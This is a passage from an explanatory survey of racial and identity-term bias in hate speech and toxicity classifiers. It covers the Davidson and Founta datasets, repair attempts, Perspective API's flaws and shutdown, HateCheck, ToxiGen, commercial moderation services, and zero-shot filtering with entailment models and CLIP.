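They therefore repeated the test on tweets that all contained the same word. With the n-word ending in "-a", the Davidson-trained classifier labelled nearly every tweet hateful or offensive, whichever group had written it. It chose the hate label for 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. With the b-word, it labelled about 99% of both groups' tweets offensive. For these two words, the trained classifier behaved almost exactly like a word list, so the group that used them more had more of its tweets flagged. Most gaps between the groups narrowed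 in this test, and some reversed, but others did neither. The Founta-trained classifier gave the hateful label to 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets with the b-word, against 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

Those two words explain only part of the gap. The Davidson-trained classifier gave one of its two harmful labels to about 22% of Black-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 14 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, the difference in how often the groups use them would account for only about 3 of those points. The rest must come from other words, or from spelling and grammar, but the team did not examine which features the classifiers relied on. Swearing in general seems to matter. Bose, Pandey and Fund reproduced one result from *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022) and broadly confirmed that swear words affect how hate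 speech classifiers treat AAE, although the size of the effect depended on what they replaced the words with.

Sap and colleagues trained small neural networks on the Davidson and Founta datasets and measured the classifiers' errors against the annotators' labels. The Davidson-trained classifier wrongly applied the "offensive" label to 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, and to 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. The Founta-trained classifier wrongly applied "abusive" to 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. Sap and colleagues calculated the rate for each label separately, so the tweets counted as "not offensive" apparently include those labelled hate speech. Some of the 46.3% may therefore be hateful tweets that the classifier put in the milder category.

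The researchers also ran the classifiers on tweets by 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, which avoids relying on the dialect model. The Davidson-trained classifier gave the offensive label an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by African American participants and 13.5% for tweets by white participants. When the researchers grouped a different set of tweets by estimated dialect, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap is smaller when measured by race, as expected, because many Black people write much of the time in something other than AAE. Both comparisons assume that the groups write equally inoffensive tweets on average.

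### Sampling, annotation and amplification

A gap like this can arise when researchers choose the posts, when annotators label them, or when a model learns from the labels.

The evidence on sampling comes mainly from comparing datasets. Tweets classified as African American English (AAE) under the same cut-off make up about a fifth of the Davidson dataset and 1.4% of the Founta dataset, which was partly sampled at random. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber suggest that some Hatebase terms common in AAE were much more popular on Twitter than the other terms, so the search returned more tweets containing them. These comparisons are circumstantial evidence because the datasets also differ in their annotators and instructions. None of these studies collected tweets in two ways and had the same annotators label both sets.

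Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, looked at what the AAE tweets in the Founta dataset were about. They used software to sort the vocabulary of 75,023 tweets into 30 topics. Most topics had little to do with dialect or abuse. Two were common in abusive tweets, and one of those, which they named "cursing", was strongly associated with AAE. Among tweets labelled abusive or hateful, this topic made up more than half of the content of those with an 80% probability of being AAE. In one typical example, someone complained about Mississippi but admitted that they had to be there for moments like these. The association between AAE and abuse in the dataset therefore seems to come mostly from casual swearing. However, the dialect model may respond to the same swear words as the annotators did, which would exaggerate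 the association.

No single word explained most of the correlations between AAE and the labels. Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn and recalculated the correlations, and almost all of them held up. The exception was the "hateful" label in the Founta dataset, where removing tweets with the n-word ending in "-a" cut the correlation from 0.14 to 0.05.

Sap and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on annotation. They took 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets and had five new workers label each one under each of three conditions. A control group saw only the tweet, a second group saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. All the workers answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

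| AAE tweets | "Yes", offensive to me | "Yes", offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| With likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| With likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced their ratings of whether it offended them. The tweets were the same in all conditions, so sampling can't explain the change.

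Besides revealing the dialect, the experiment's instructions told workers that the n-word with a final "-a" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE. Some workers may have changed their answers because they understood the tweets better, and others because they had been told what to think or did not want to seem prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white. The results show that different instructions can produce quite different labels for the same tweets, but they do not show which labels AAE speakers would have chosen.

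More careful annotators did not reliably solve the problem. Activists helped to label Waseem's dataset, yet the classifier trained on it still gave the sexism label to Black-aligned tweets about twice as often as to white-aligned ones. Some mistakes probably came from haste. Davidson and colleagues found that their workers had labelled a tweet as hate speech even though it was objecting to a slur. It asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" Redskins, a football team whose name was a slur for Native Americans. 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta dataset were in Venezuela, and Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber questioned whether they all understood English well enough.

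A model can also widen a gap that is already in its labels. Suppose annotators labelled 84% of AAE tweets toxic, and a model can recognise the dialect but little else about the tweets. It will make the fewest mistakes by calling all of them toxic, which raises the toxic share from 84% to 100%. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, point out that a high false positive rate is a sign of this, because false positives are tweets the annotators had called harmless.

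Halevy and colleagues' results fit that pattern. On the Founta dataset, a simple model based on words and word pairs flagged 23.5% of the AAE tweets labelled harmless and 3.6% of other harmless tweets. It missed 4.0% of the AAE tweets labelled toxic and 14.7% of other toxic tweets. Both gaps made AAE look more toxic than the annotators had said it was. But only 17 AAE tweets in the test set were labelled harmless, so the 23.5% is four tweets. Sap and colleagues found larger gaps in the same direction, and they report that their findings held whichever classifier they used in preliminary experiments. Amplification by the model is hard to separate completely from annotation bias, because the model may have learned to associate the dialect with toxicity from mislabelled tweets in the training data.

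### Attempts to repair the classifiers

Relabelling tens of thousands of tweets is slow and expensive, so several teams tried to correct the models while keeping the labels. Xia and colleagues used adversarial training, in which two parts of a model work against each other. An encoder turns each tweet into a string of numbers. A classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is toxic, and an adversary uses the same numbers to guess whether it is in AAE. After the adversary has learned to guess the dialect, the encoder and classifier are adjusted to minimise

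α × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50:50)

and the two steps alternate. If this works, the numbers keep what is useful for judging toxicity and lose what identifies the dialect. The team set α to 0.05.

On the Founta dataset, the share of AAE tweets wrongly labelled abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On the Davidson dataset, the equivalent rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues blamed the labels, because annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set as toxic, leaving only 49 where the method could show an improvement. The adversary's accuracy at guessing the dialect fell by at most about 10 points before the classifier began to fail. When nearly every AAE tweet is labelled toxic, dialect is a good predictor of the label, and a model that ignores it will get more of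 those labels wrong.

Zhou and colleagues used a newer language model, RoBERTa, to compare several repairs on the Founta dataset. One method trains the main model alongside a second model that receives only the dialect probabilities, so that the main model is less likely to learn the dialect itself. Researchers then discard the second model. Other methods remove training tweets. AFLite drops tweets that very simple classifiers label correctly, because a telltale word may be all that makes them easy. DataMaps sorts tweets by how confident a model is in their labels during training, and the researchers tried keeping only the hard ones.

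They also tried changing the labels. They used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic. The last two columns of the table come from a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race.

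| Method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Second model for dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| DataMaps, hard tweets only | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling did best on AAE, but it beat the best filtering method by only one percentage point. The difference is clearer in the tweets sorted by author's race. Keeping only hard tweets reduced flags for both groups, but proportionally more for white authors, so the ratio of Black to white authors' flag rates rose from 1.74 to 1.84. Relabelling lowered the ratio, but only to 1.53.

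Zhou and colleagues offered this as a demonstration and warned against using it in practice. Three of them checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84%. The rewriting could also erase evidence, as when GPT-3 turned one use of the n-word into "guy", which settles in advance whether the word was an insult. Because the researchers did not correct the test labels, they could not tell how much of the slightly lower score of the model trained on the new labels was due to real mistakes and how much to bad test labels.

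These methods also worked poorly on the Davidson dataset. When Zhou and colleagues kept only its easy tweets, 99.7% of them were toxic, which left almost no harmless examples to learn from. Training with a second model for dialect lowered the false positive rate on AAE only from 24.8% to 22.9%.

Halevy and colleagues tried adding a second, specialised classifier. When a general classifier flagged a tweet that the dialect model identified as AAE, the second classifier, built on a language model trained on a large collection of AAE tweets, made the decision. On the Founta dataset, this cut the false positive rate for AAE from 22.9% to 18.3%, but the test contained 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the difference is less than one tweet per run on average. They also read the 17 AAE tweets that the system misclassified in one run and concluded that six had been mislabelled in the original data. They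 wrote that relabelling the old data or building a new dataset was essential. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, found that balancing the training data between groups made models fairer by gender but not by race.

### Work since then

Later studies have mostly looked for the same bias in other systems. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six well-known tools on tweets, YouTube comments and interview transcripts. Most were biased against AAE in most settings, even after statistical controls for grammar and meaning. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies during training so that it learns to produce the ones people prefer. They matched human preferences less well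 on AAE than on mainstream white English, with accuracy about 4% lower on average, and often gave AAE texts lower scores. Reward models are trained on people's preferences between replies, so keyword searches for slurs are unlikely to be the cause, but the human judgements may be.

Yuan and Rizoiu (2025) argue that expanding a hate speech dataset with posts labelled under the same definition only adds more of the same bias, and propose training one model on several datasets with different definitions. That could help where the datasets have different biases. It is less promising for African American English (AAE), since classifiers trained on each of the five datasets that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tested flagged Black-aligned tweets more often. No relabelled version of the Davidson or Founta dataset seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

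## Toxicity scores, identity terms and hate without slurs

Perspective API brought trained classifiers into everyday use. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched the free service in 2017. News publishers, including the New York Times, used it to help moderate readers' comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. A website sends it text, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity" and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack.

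### From human ratings to a score

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the discussion. As with other trained classifiers, only people applied this definition. Rieder and Skop (2021) explain in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that crowd workers rated comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and other sources on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. A neural network then learned to predict the labels.

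Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that under the published definition a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the workers' instructions allowed them to call a comment toxic for either reason.

The score estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic, so a higher score doesn't mean a worse insult. Nor does a score of 0.7 mean that 70% of such comments on a given site are toxic, because Jigsaw scaled the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in that dataset were toxic. On a site with similar comments, but where only 5% of them are toxic, the share would be

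(0.7 × 0.05/0.5) / (0.7 × 0.05/0.5 + 0.3 × 0.95/0.5) ≈ 0.11

or about 11%.

Each website chooses its own threshold and what to do with comments that score above it. According to Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, a comment system for news sites by default rejected any comment that scored above 0.8. Other sites warned people before they posted, or let moderators sort comments by score and deal with them in batches. Jigsaw advised against removing comments without human review.

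### Why the word "gay" raised the score

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They compared how often identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column below is an estimate based on their rounded figures and the 9.6% toxicity rate in their test set.

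| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A model that labelled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would be right more often than wrong. This would be true even if every human label were correct. Part of the dialect problem, by contrast, came from annotators who mistook African American English (AAE) for abuse.

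### Swapping one identity term for another

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates with a gap and filled it with each of 51 identity terms, which gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. When two sentences differ only in the identity term, any difference in their scores is due to that term.

Take the harmless template "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and a hateful one, "I hate all ___ people". Suppose a simplified classifier adds up weights to get a total s, and the score is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The harmless wording contributes −2 and the hateful wording +2, while "Canadian" contributes 0 and "gay" +2.5. (These weights are invented.)

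| | Canadian | gay |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless template | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Hateful template | 0.88 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches both hateful sentences but also flags the harmless one about being gay. The swap moves the harmless score by 0.50 and the hateful score by only 0.11, because a score can't rise above 1. Testing only hateful sentences would therefore hide most of the bias.

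AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective gave a toxicity score of 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French to a comment that the writer introduced as his story "as a gay man". Changing a person's name can also change the score. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69.

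Dixon and colleagues repaired their classifier by adding harmless text to its training data. For the terms most overrepresented in toxic comments, they added passages from Wikipedia articles until the toxic share of texts containing each term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. They added 4,620 passages in all, most of them probably for "gay", judging by the figures above. The passages didn't need labeling because encyclopedia articles are rarely toxic, and 99.5% of the 1,000 that were checked were harmless.

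They measured the remaining bias by adding up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate:

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over all terms t

This total fell by about 29%, but it rose by about 5% in a control model that received 4,620 random passages, so extra text alone did not explain the improvement. The repair barely affected performance on ordinary comments. AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment outscores a random harmless one, fell from 0.960 to 0.959.

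The repair took little effort but left most of the variation in place. It also depended on the list of 51 terms that the researchers had chosen by hand, so a group not named on the list got neither a test nor extra examples. The templates are also much simpler than real comments, which is one reason *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) added a test set of nearly two million real ones, including 450,000 labelled with the identities they mention.

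Toxic templates like the ones Dixon and colleagues give as examples also can't show whether a repair makes the classifier miss veiled insults, because they all contain open abuse such as "hate" or "gross". Suppose, using the invented weights, that a veiled insult about gay people contains no hostile word, so its wording contributes −2, just like the harmless template. The biased classifier gives it 0.62 and flags it only because it contains "gay". If a repair cuts the weight of "gay" to 0.5, both the self-description and the veiled insult drop to 0.18 and pass.

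### HateCheck's small tests

HateCheck, a set of test cases that Röttger and colleagues wrote for hate speech detectors, covers many more kinds of sentence. They drew up 59 candidate tests from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and kept 29. Of these, 18 contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble them. The tests contain 3,728 cases, which average about nine words, and many come from templates filled with the names of seven groups.

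Each test isolates one ability a detector should have, such as noticing a negation or recognising that a writer is quoting hate to condemn it. The researchers tested Perspective's identity attack score in December 2020, with a threshold of 0.5. They also tested BERT models, including one trained to pick out the hateful tweets in the Davidson dataset.

| Test | Correct result | Flagged by Perspective | Flagged by BERT (Davidson data) |
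|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Flag | 100% | 87.2% |
| Implicit insults | Flag | 85.0% | 71.4% |
| "___ lives do not matter" and similar | Flag | 96.4% | 85.0% |
| "No ___ deserves to die" and similar | Pass | 96.2% | 87.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Pass | 84.4% | 73.4% |
| "You have to stop calling ___ disgusting" and similar | Pass | 81.6% | 70.9% |
| "I live with two ___" and similar | Pass | 15.9% | 79.4% |
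| "I love ___" and similar | Pass | 46.0% | 78.3% |
| Harmless swearing | Pass | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Perspective flagged sentences denying that a group's lives matter at almost exactly the same rate as sentences denying that anyone in the group deserves to die. It seems to have reacted to a group's name near words about death or hatred, regardless of how negation changed the meaning. This also makes it more likely to flag counter-speech (replies that challenge hateful posts), because people who object to hate often have to repeat it. Perspective also flagged 71.6% of reclaimed slurs.

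Overall, it classified 89.5% of the hateful cases correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. SiftNinja, another commercial detector, correctly classified only 9.0% of the hateful cases but 86.6% of the harmless ones.

Perspective rarely flagged neutral mentions of a group, and it classified about 80% of cases from the shared templates correctly for all seven groups. The BERT model was right on only 34.9% of these cases when they were about women, compared with about 70% for each other group. Jigsaw's work on identity terms may explain the difference, though the models also differ in many other ways. Both models handled swearing well. Röttger and colleagues suggest training on more examples of negated hate, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech.

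A good result on a HateCheck test only means that a detector lacks one weakness, because the sentences are short and unusually clear. The slur tests don't transfer easily between languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten more languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

### Hateful text with no slur in it

Even HateCheck's implicit insults are fairly blunt. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen*, a much larger collection of subtler ones. They used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic and half harmless. No slur or swear word appears in 98.2% of the statements. By their count, the same is true of only 30.2% of the tweets in the Davidson dataset. One toxic example, which contains no word that a list could reasonably ban, claims that an unnamed group was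 "bred to be good at sports and entertainment" and little else.

People checked 792 of ToxiGen's machine-generated statements and thought humans had written 90.5% of them. On these statements, two existing classifiers each had an AUC of 0.57, where guessing would score 0.5. After training on ToxiGen, they reached 0.96 and 0.93. The gains were smaller on three collections of human-written text, where one classifier rose from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66.

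The training labels are also imperfect because they record what the researchers asked GPT-3 to write. When annotators checked 125 statements generated by the ordinary method, their judgements matched the intended label for 95.2% of the harmless statements but only 67.7% of the toxic ones.

Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that classifiers flag harmless text and miss hateful text because they rely on mentions of minority groups. A classifier that has learned to associate a group's name with abuse flags harmless sentences that contain the name. It is also less likely to have learned what makes a sentence demeaning, so it misses insults that lack the usual signs. Harmless text that contains a group's name, a slur or a hostile word such as "disgusting" tends to score too high, and hateful text without these signs tends to score too low. Word lists make the same two errors more rigidly.

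### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services for these errors, using more than five million queries sent between March and August 2024. By then Jigsaw had developed a new model for Perspective, trained on 38 million labelled records (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, *A New Generation of Perspective API*, 2022).

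The table compares two of the four datasets. HateXplain consists of short posts with a lot of open abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
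| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service flagged more harmless posts on HateXplain and missed more hateful ones on SBIC. Perspective showed an even sharper contrast on a human-checked part of ToxiGen, where it flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Most ToxiGen statements were meant to name a group, so missing identity terms probably don't explain all these misses. The figures fit a classifier that no longer reacts much to group names but still needs hostile words to recognise hate.

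The threshold accounts for some of the errors. On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements, with some additional false positives. On HateXplain, its AUC was 0.70, and no threshold would have separated the two kinds of post well. Perspective did best on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, with an AUC of 0.97. Jigsaw's documentation reports a similar 0.97 to 0.99, so a customer who relied on it would have expected far better results than Perspective achieved on the other three datasets.

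The researchers also repeated the swap test on Dixon's templates and real posts from HateXplain, replacing terms for majority groups with terms for minorities, or the reverse, in 34 pairs. On average, "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 compared with its majority counterpart, seven years after Jigsaw had described the problem. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of this kind. In HateXplain itself, 85% of the sentences with neutral terms for minorities were labelled as hate, so a classifier trained on such data would learn the same association that Dixon and colleagues found on Wikipedia.

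Across the experiments, the services over-moderated harmless text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. Google's service was the most extreme. Of 200 hateful and 200 harmless ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, it flagged 385, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. The services tended to under-moderate hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. In most swap tests, terms for Latino people slightly lowered the score compared with "white". Hartmann and colleagues suspect that training data contains too few attacks on these groups.

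The services both flagged harmless text that named LGBTQIA+ people and missed implied attacks on them. The researchers estimated how much each word contributed to the wrong decisions by masking words and checking how the score changed. Terms such as "gay" and "jews" pushed harmless texts over the threshold, while pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" helped keep hateful texts under it.

Some of these errors may be labeling mistakes in the datasets. When two of the researchers reread a sample, they judged that 2 to 13% of the supposed false positives, depending on the service, were hateful, and that 7 to 12% of the misses were not. They were unsure about many others. These labeling mistakes are too few to explain the main pattern, but they make small differences between services hard to interpret. The results describe the services as they were in 2024, and the owners can change their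 services at any time.

### What research loses when Perspective closes

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw won't help customers move to another service.

Researchers had come to depend on Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* surveys 241 papers that use or study the service, including 50 that used it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. The paper mainly argues that a research field should own and govern its measuring instruments, because a company can change or withdraw a tool it controls.

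Even before Perspective closed, its scores were hard to compare over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without letting users choose a version or publishing a full record of changes. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. A study that compared an old score with a new one could therefore mistake an update to Perspective for a difference between models.

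Retraining was reasonable in itself, since slurs and coded language change. *Bye Bye Perspective API* proposes that a successor permanently label each version so that researchers can repeat old measurements. It also recommends publishing the training data and details about the annotators. Without this information, outsiders could show that Perspective penalised AAE, but not whether the cause was the choice of texts, the instructions or the annotators.

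Using one tool for several jobs made its errors harder to notice. Developers might remove every text that Perspective flags as toxic, train a language model on the rest, and then use Perspective to check the model's output. If the filter wrongly removed harmless writing about gay people, the model may rarely produce such writing, and its low toxicity score will look like a success. Human labels or an independent classifier would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

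Perspective may not have been worse than its competitors. Researchers know more about its failures than about those of more secretive services because Jigsaw published its own evidence of bias, released datasets and ran a public competition to reduce the problem. There is also no obvious replacement, since Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and so reflects much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

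To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can still compare new classifiers with those scores, but after December 31 they won't be able to test how changing one word in a sentence affects Perspective's score.

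## Short text labels used as zero-shot filters

A zero-shot filter does not need the labelled examples that caused many of the trained classifiers' errors with African American English and identity terms. A developer writes a short label, such as "violence" or "this text is hateful", and a model trained for another task scores how well each post or image fits it. Skewed keyword searches and hurried annotators no longer affect the result directly, but the result depends on what the model learned about the label's words in its original training.

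Filtering with short text labels became practical between 2019 and 2021 with language models that judge whether one text implies another, and with CLIP, which compares images with captions. These models are much weaker than those of 2026, so the error rates below don't carry over to the newest filters. But developers still use the method, and some still use CLIP itself.

### Testing what a post implies

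Some language models learn entailment, the task of predicting whether one text implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing the guitar on stage" implies "Someone is making music". To turn such a model into a hate speech filter, a developer supplies a post as the first text and a sentence such as "That contains hate speech" as the second.

Goldzycher and Schneider (2022), in *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, did this with BART, a language model that had learned entailment from general English and had seen no examples labelled for hate speech. The model scores each of the three answers. Following its makers' advice, they dropped the score for "neither" and turned the other two into a probability:

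probability of hate speech = eᴱ / (eᴱ + eᶜ)

Here E is the score for "implies" and C is the score for "contradicts". The filter flags a post if the probability is at least 0.5, which happens when E is at least as high as C.

Dropping the third answer can change the outcome. Suppose a post scores 1 for "implies", 0 for "contradicts" and 5 for "neither". With all three answers in the sum, the probability of "implies" is about 2%. Without "neither" it is 73%, and the filter flags the post. (These scores are invented.)

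Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the sentence. On HateCheck, "That contains hate speech" scored 79.4% and "That is hateful" only 66.6%, although most people would read them as nearly the same rule. A filter that flagged everything would have scored 68.8%, the share of cases that are hateful. The best wording beat the 2020 version of Perspective API, which scored 76.6%, but the average across all wordings was 75.1%. A developer still needs some labelled test cases to find out which wording works best.

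With the best wording, the filter flagged only 4% of neutral mentions of a group, but it wrongly flagged every sentence that condemned hate, two thirds of the reclaimed slurs and more than half of the harmless swearing. It seems to have treated almost any kind of hostile language as hate speech.

Goldzycher and Schneider tried to correct this with four additional checks, each made from more sentences of the same type:

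- If the post fits none of seven sentences such as "This text is about women" or "This text is about Muslims", the filter passes it.
- If the post contains a quotation, the filter judges the quotation first and then tests whether the rest of the post supports it. It flags the post only if the quotation is hateful and the writer supports it.
- If the post fits "This text is about myself", the filter passes it, because people often use reclaimed slurs about themselves.
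- If the post mentions a protected group, has a negative tone and fits a sentence about insects, rats or similar animals, the filter flags it as a dehumanising comparison.

The table shows the share of cases that the filter judged correctly.

| HateCheck test | One sentence | With all four checks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mentions of a group | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 0% | 100% |
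| Condemning hate without quoting it | 0% | 8.5% |
| "No ___ deserves to die" and similar | 33.1% | 38.4% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 33.3% | 65.4% |
| Harmless swearing | 43.0% | 93.0% |
| Abuse of a person, but not as a member of a group | 7.7% | 78.5% |
| Hate with a slur | 85.4% | 72.9% |
| Implicit insults | 89.3% | 76.4% |
| All cases | 79.4% | 87.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the checks on targets and quotations. The first three checks can only change a label from hateful to not hateful, so they also cleared some hateful posts. The target check lowered accuracy on hate with a slur by 14.6 points, perhaps because the slur was the only word that named the group. The check for self-description doubled accuracy on reclaimed slurs but lowered it by 10 points on implicit insults. The animal check was meant to catch more implicit insults but did not.

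The check that scored perfectly on quotations lost its whole gain when Goldzycher and Schneider extended it to also look for hate in the rest of the post. They suspect the model mistook the strong emotion in replies to hate for hate itself. The filter would therefore still wrongly flag many posts by people who object to hate.

Because the researchers had chosen the wording and designed the checks by studying errors on HateCheck, they also tested the filter on ETHOS, a set of 997 comments from YouTube and Reddit. The checks raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%, close to the 80.0% of a BERT model trained on ETHOS. The target check alone added 9.1 points, and the quotation check added none. With a list of seven groups, the target check had added only 5.9 points. It reached 9.1 after the researchers replaced the groups with seven broader characteristics, such as religion and disability, which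 also matched the definition of hate speech used for ETHOS.

### Images and captions in one space

OpenAI's CLIP can compare a picture with a text, whereas an entailment model compares only texts. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on pairs of images and accompanying texts from the web. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length. To match images with their texts, training uses batches of 32,768 pairs and adjusts both parts so that the lists for true pairs become more similar and those for all other combinations in the batch become less similar.

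The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two strings, treated as arrows from the same starting point:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the strings had only two numbers each, with (3, 4) for a photograph, (4, 3) for the label "beach" and (4, −3) for "violence". All three arrows have length 5, so the photograph's similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 to "beach" and (12 − 12)/25 = 0 to "violence". Real strings have hundreds of numbers, and similarities between images and texts are usually much lower. LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, includes only pairs with a similarity above 0.3.

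The wording of a label affects the result for images too. A one-word label may have several meanings, as with "crane" (a bird or a machine) and "boxer" (an athlete or a breed of dog). The ambiguous word can therefore be in the harm vocabulary itself, as well as in the post, where it occurs with a word list. CLIP's training data also contained few one-word captions, so Radford and colleagues put each label into a sentence, "A photo of a ...", which raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging 80 different sentences added another 3.5 points.

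### Separate thresholds and competing labels

A developer can turn these similarities into decisions in two ways. One is to give each label its own threshold and flag any image whose similarity to a label exceeds that label's threshold. The labels then work independently, so adding one may increase the number of flagged images but can't reduce it, as with adding a word to a blocklist.

The other way is to make the labels compete. The software multiplies each similarity by a constant to get a score s, and then divides 100% among the labels:

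share of label i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Suppose a picture scores 3.0 for "violence" and 2.0 for "ordinary photo". Since e³ is about 20.1 and e² about 7.4, "violence" gets 20.1 out of 27.5, or 73%, and "ordinary photo" gets 27%. The developer then adds the label "surgery", for which the picture scores 4.0.

| Label | Score | Share with two labels | Share with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
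| Violence | 3.0 | 73% | 24% |
| Ordinary photo | 2.0 | 27% | 9% |
| Surgery | 4.0 | – | 67% |

A filter that flags pictures with a share above 50% for "violence" would flag this one before the addition and pass it afterwards, even though neither the picture nor its score for "violence" has changed. If the filter instead applied a threshold of 2.5 to the "violence" score, it would flag the picture both times. Small differences in similarity can produce such shifts. CLIP's constant can be as high as 100, and at that value a gap of 1.0 between two scores corresponds to a gap of only 0.01 in similarity.

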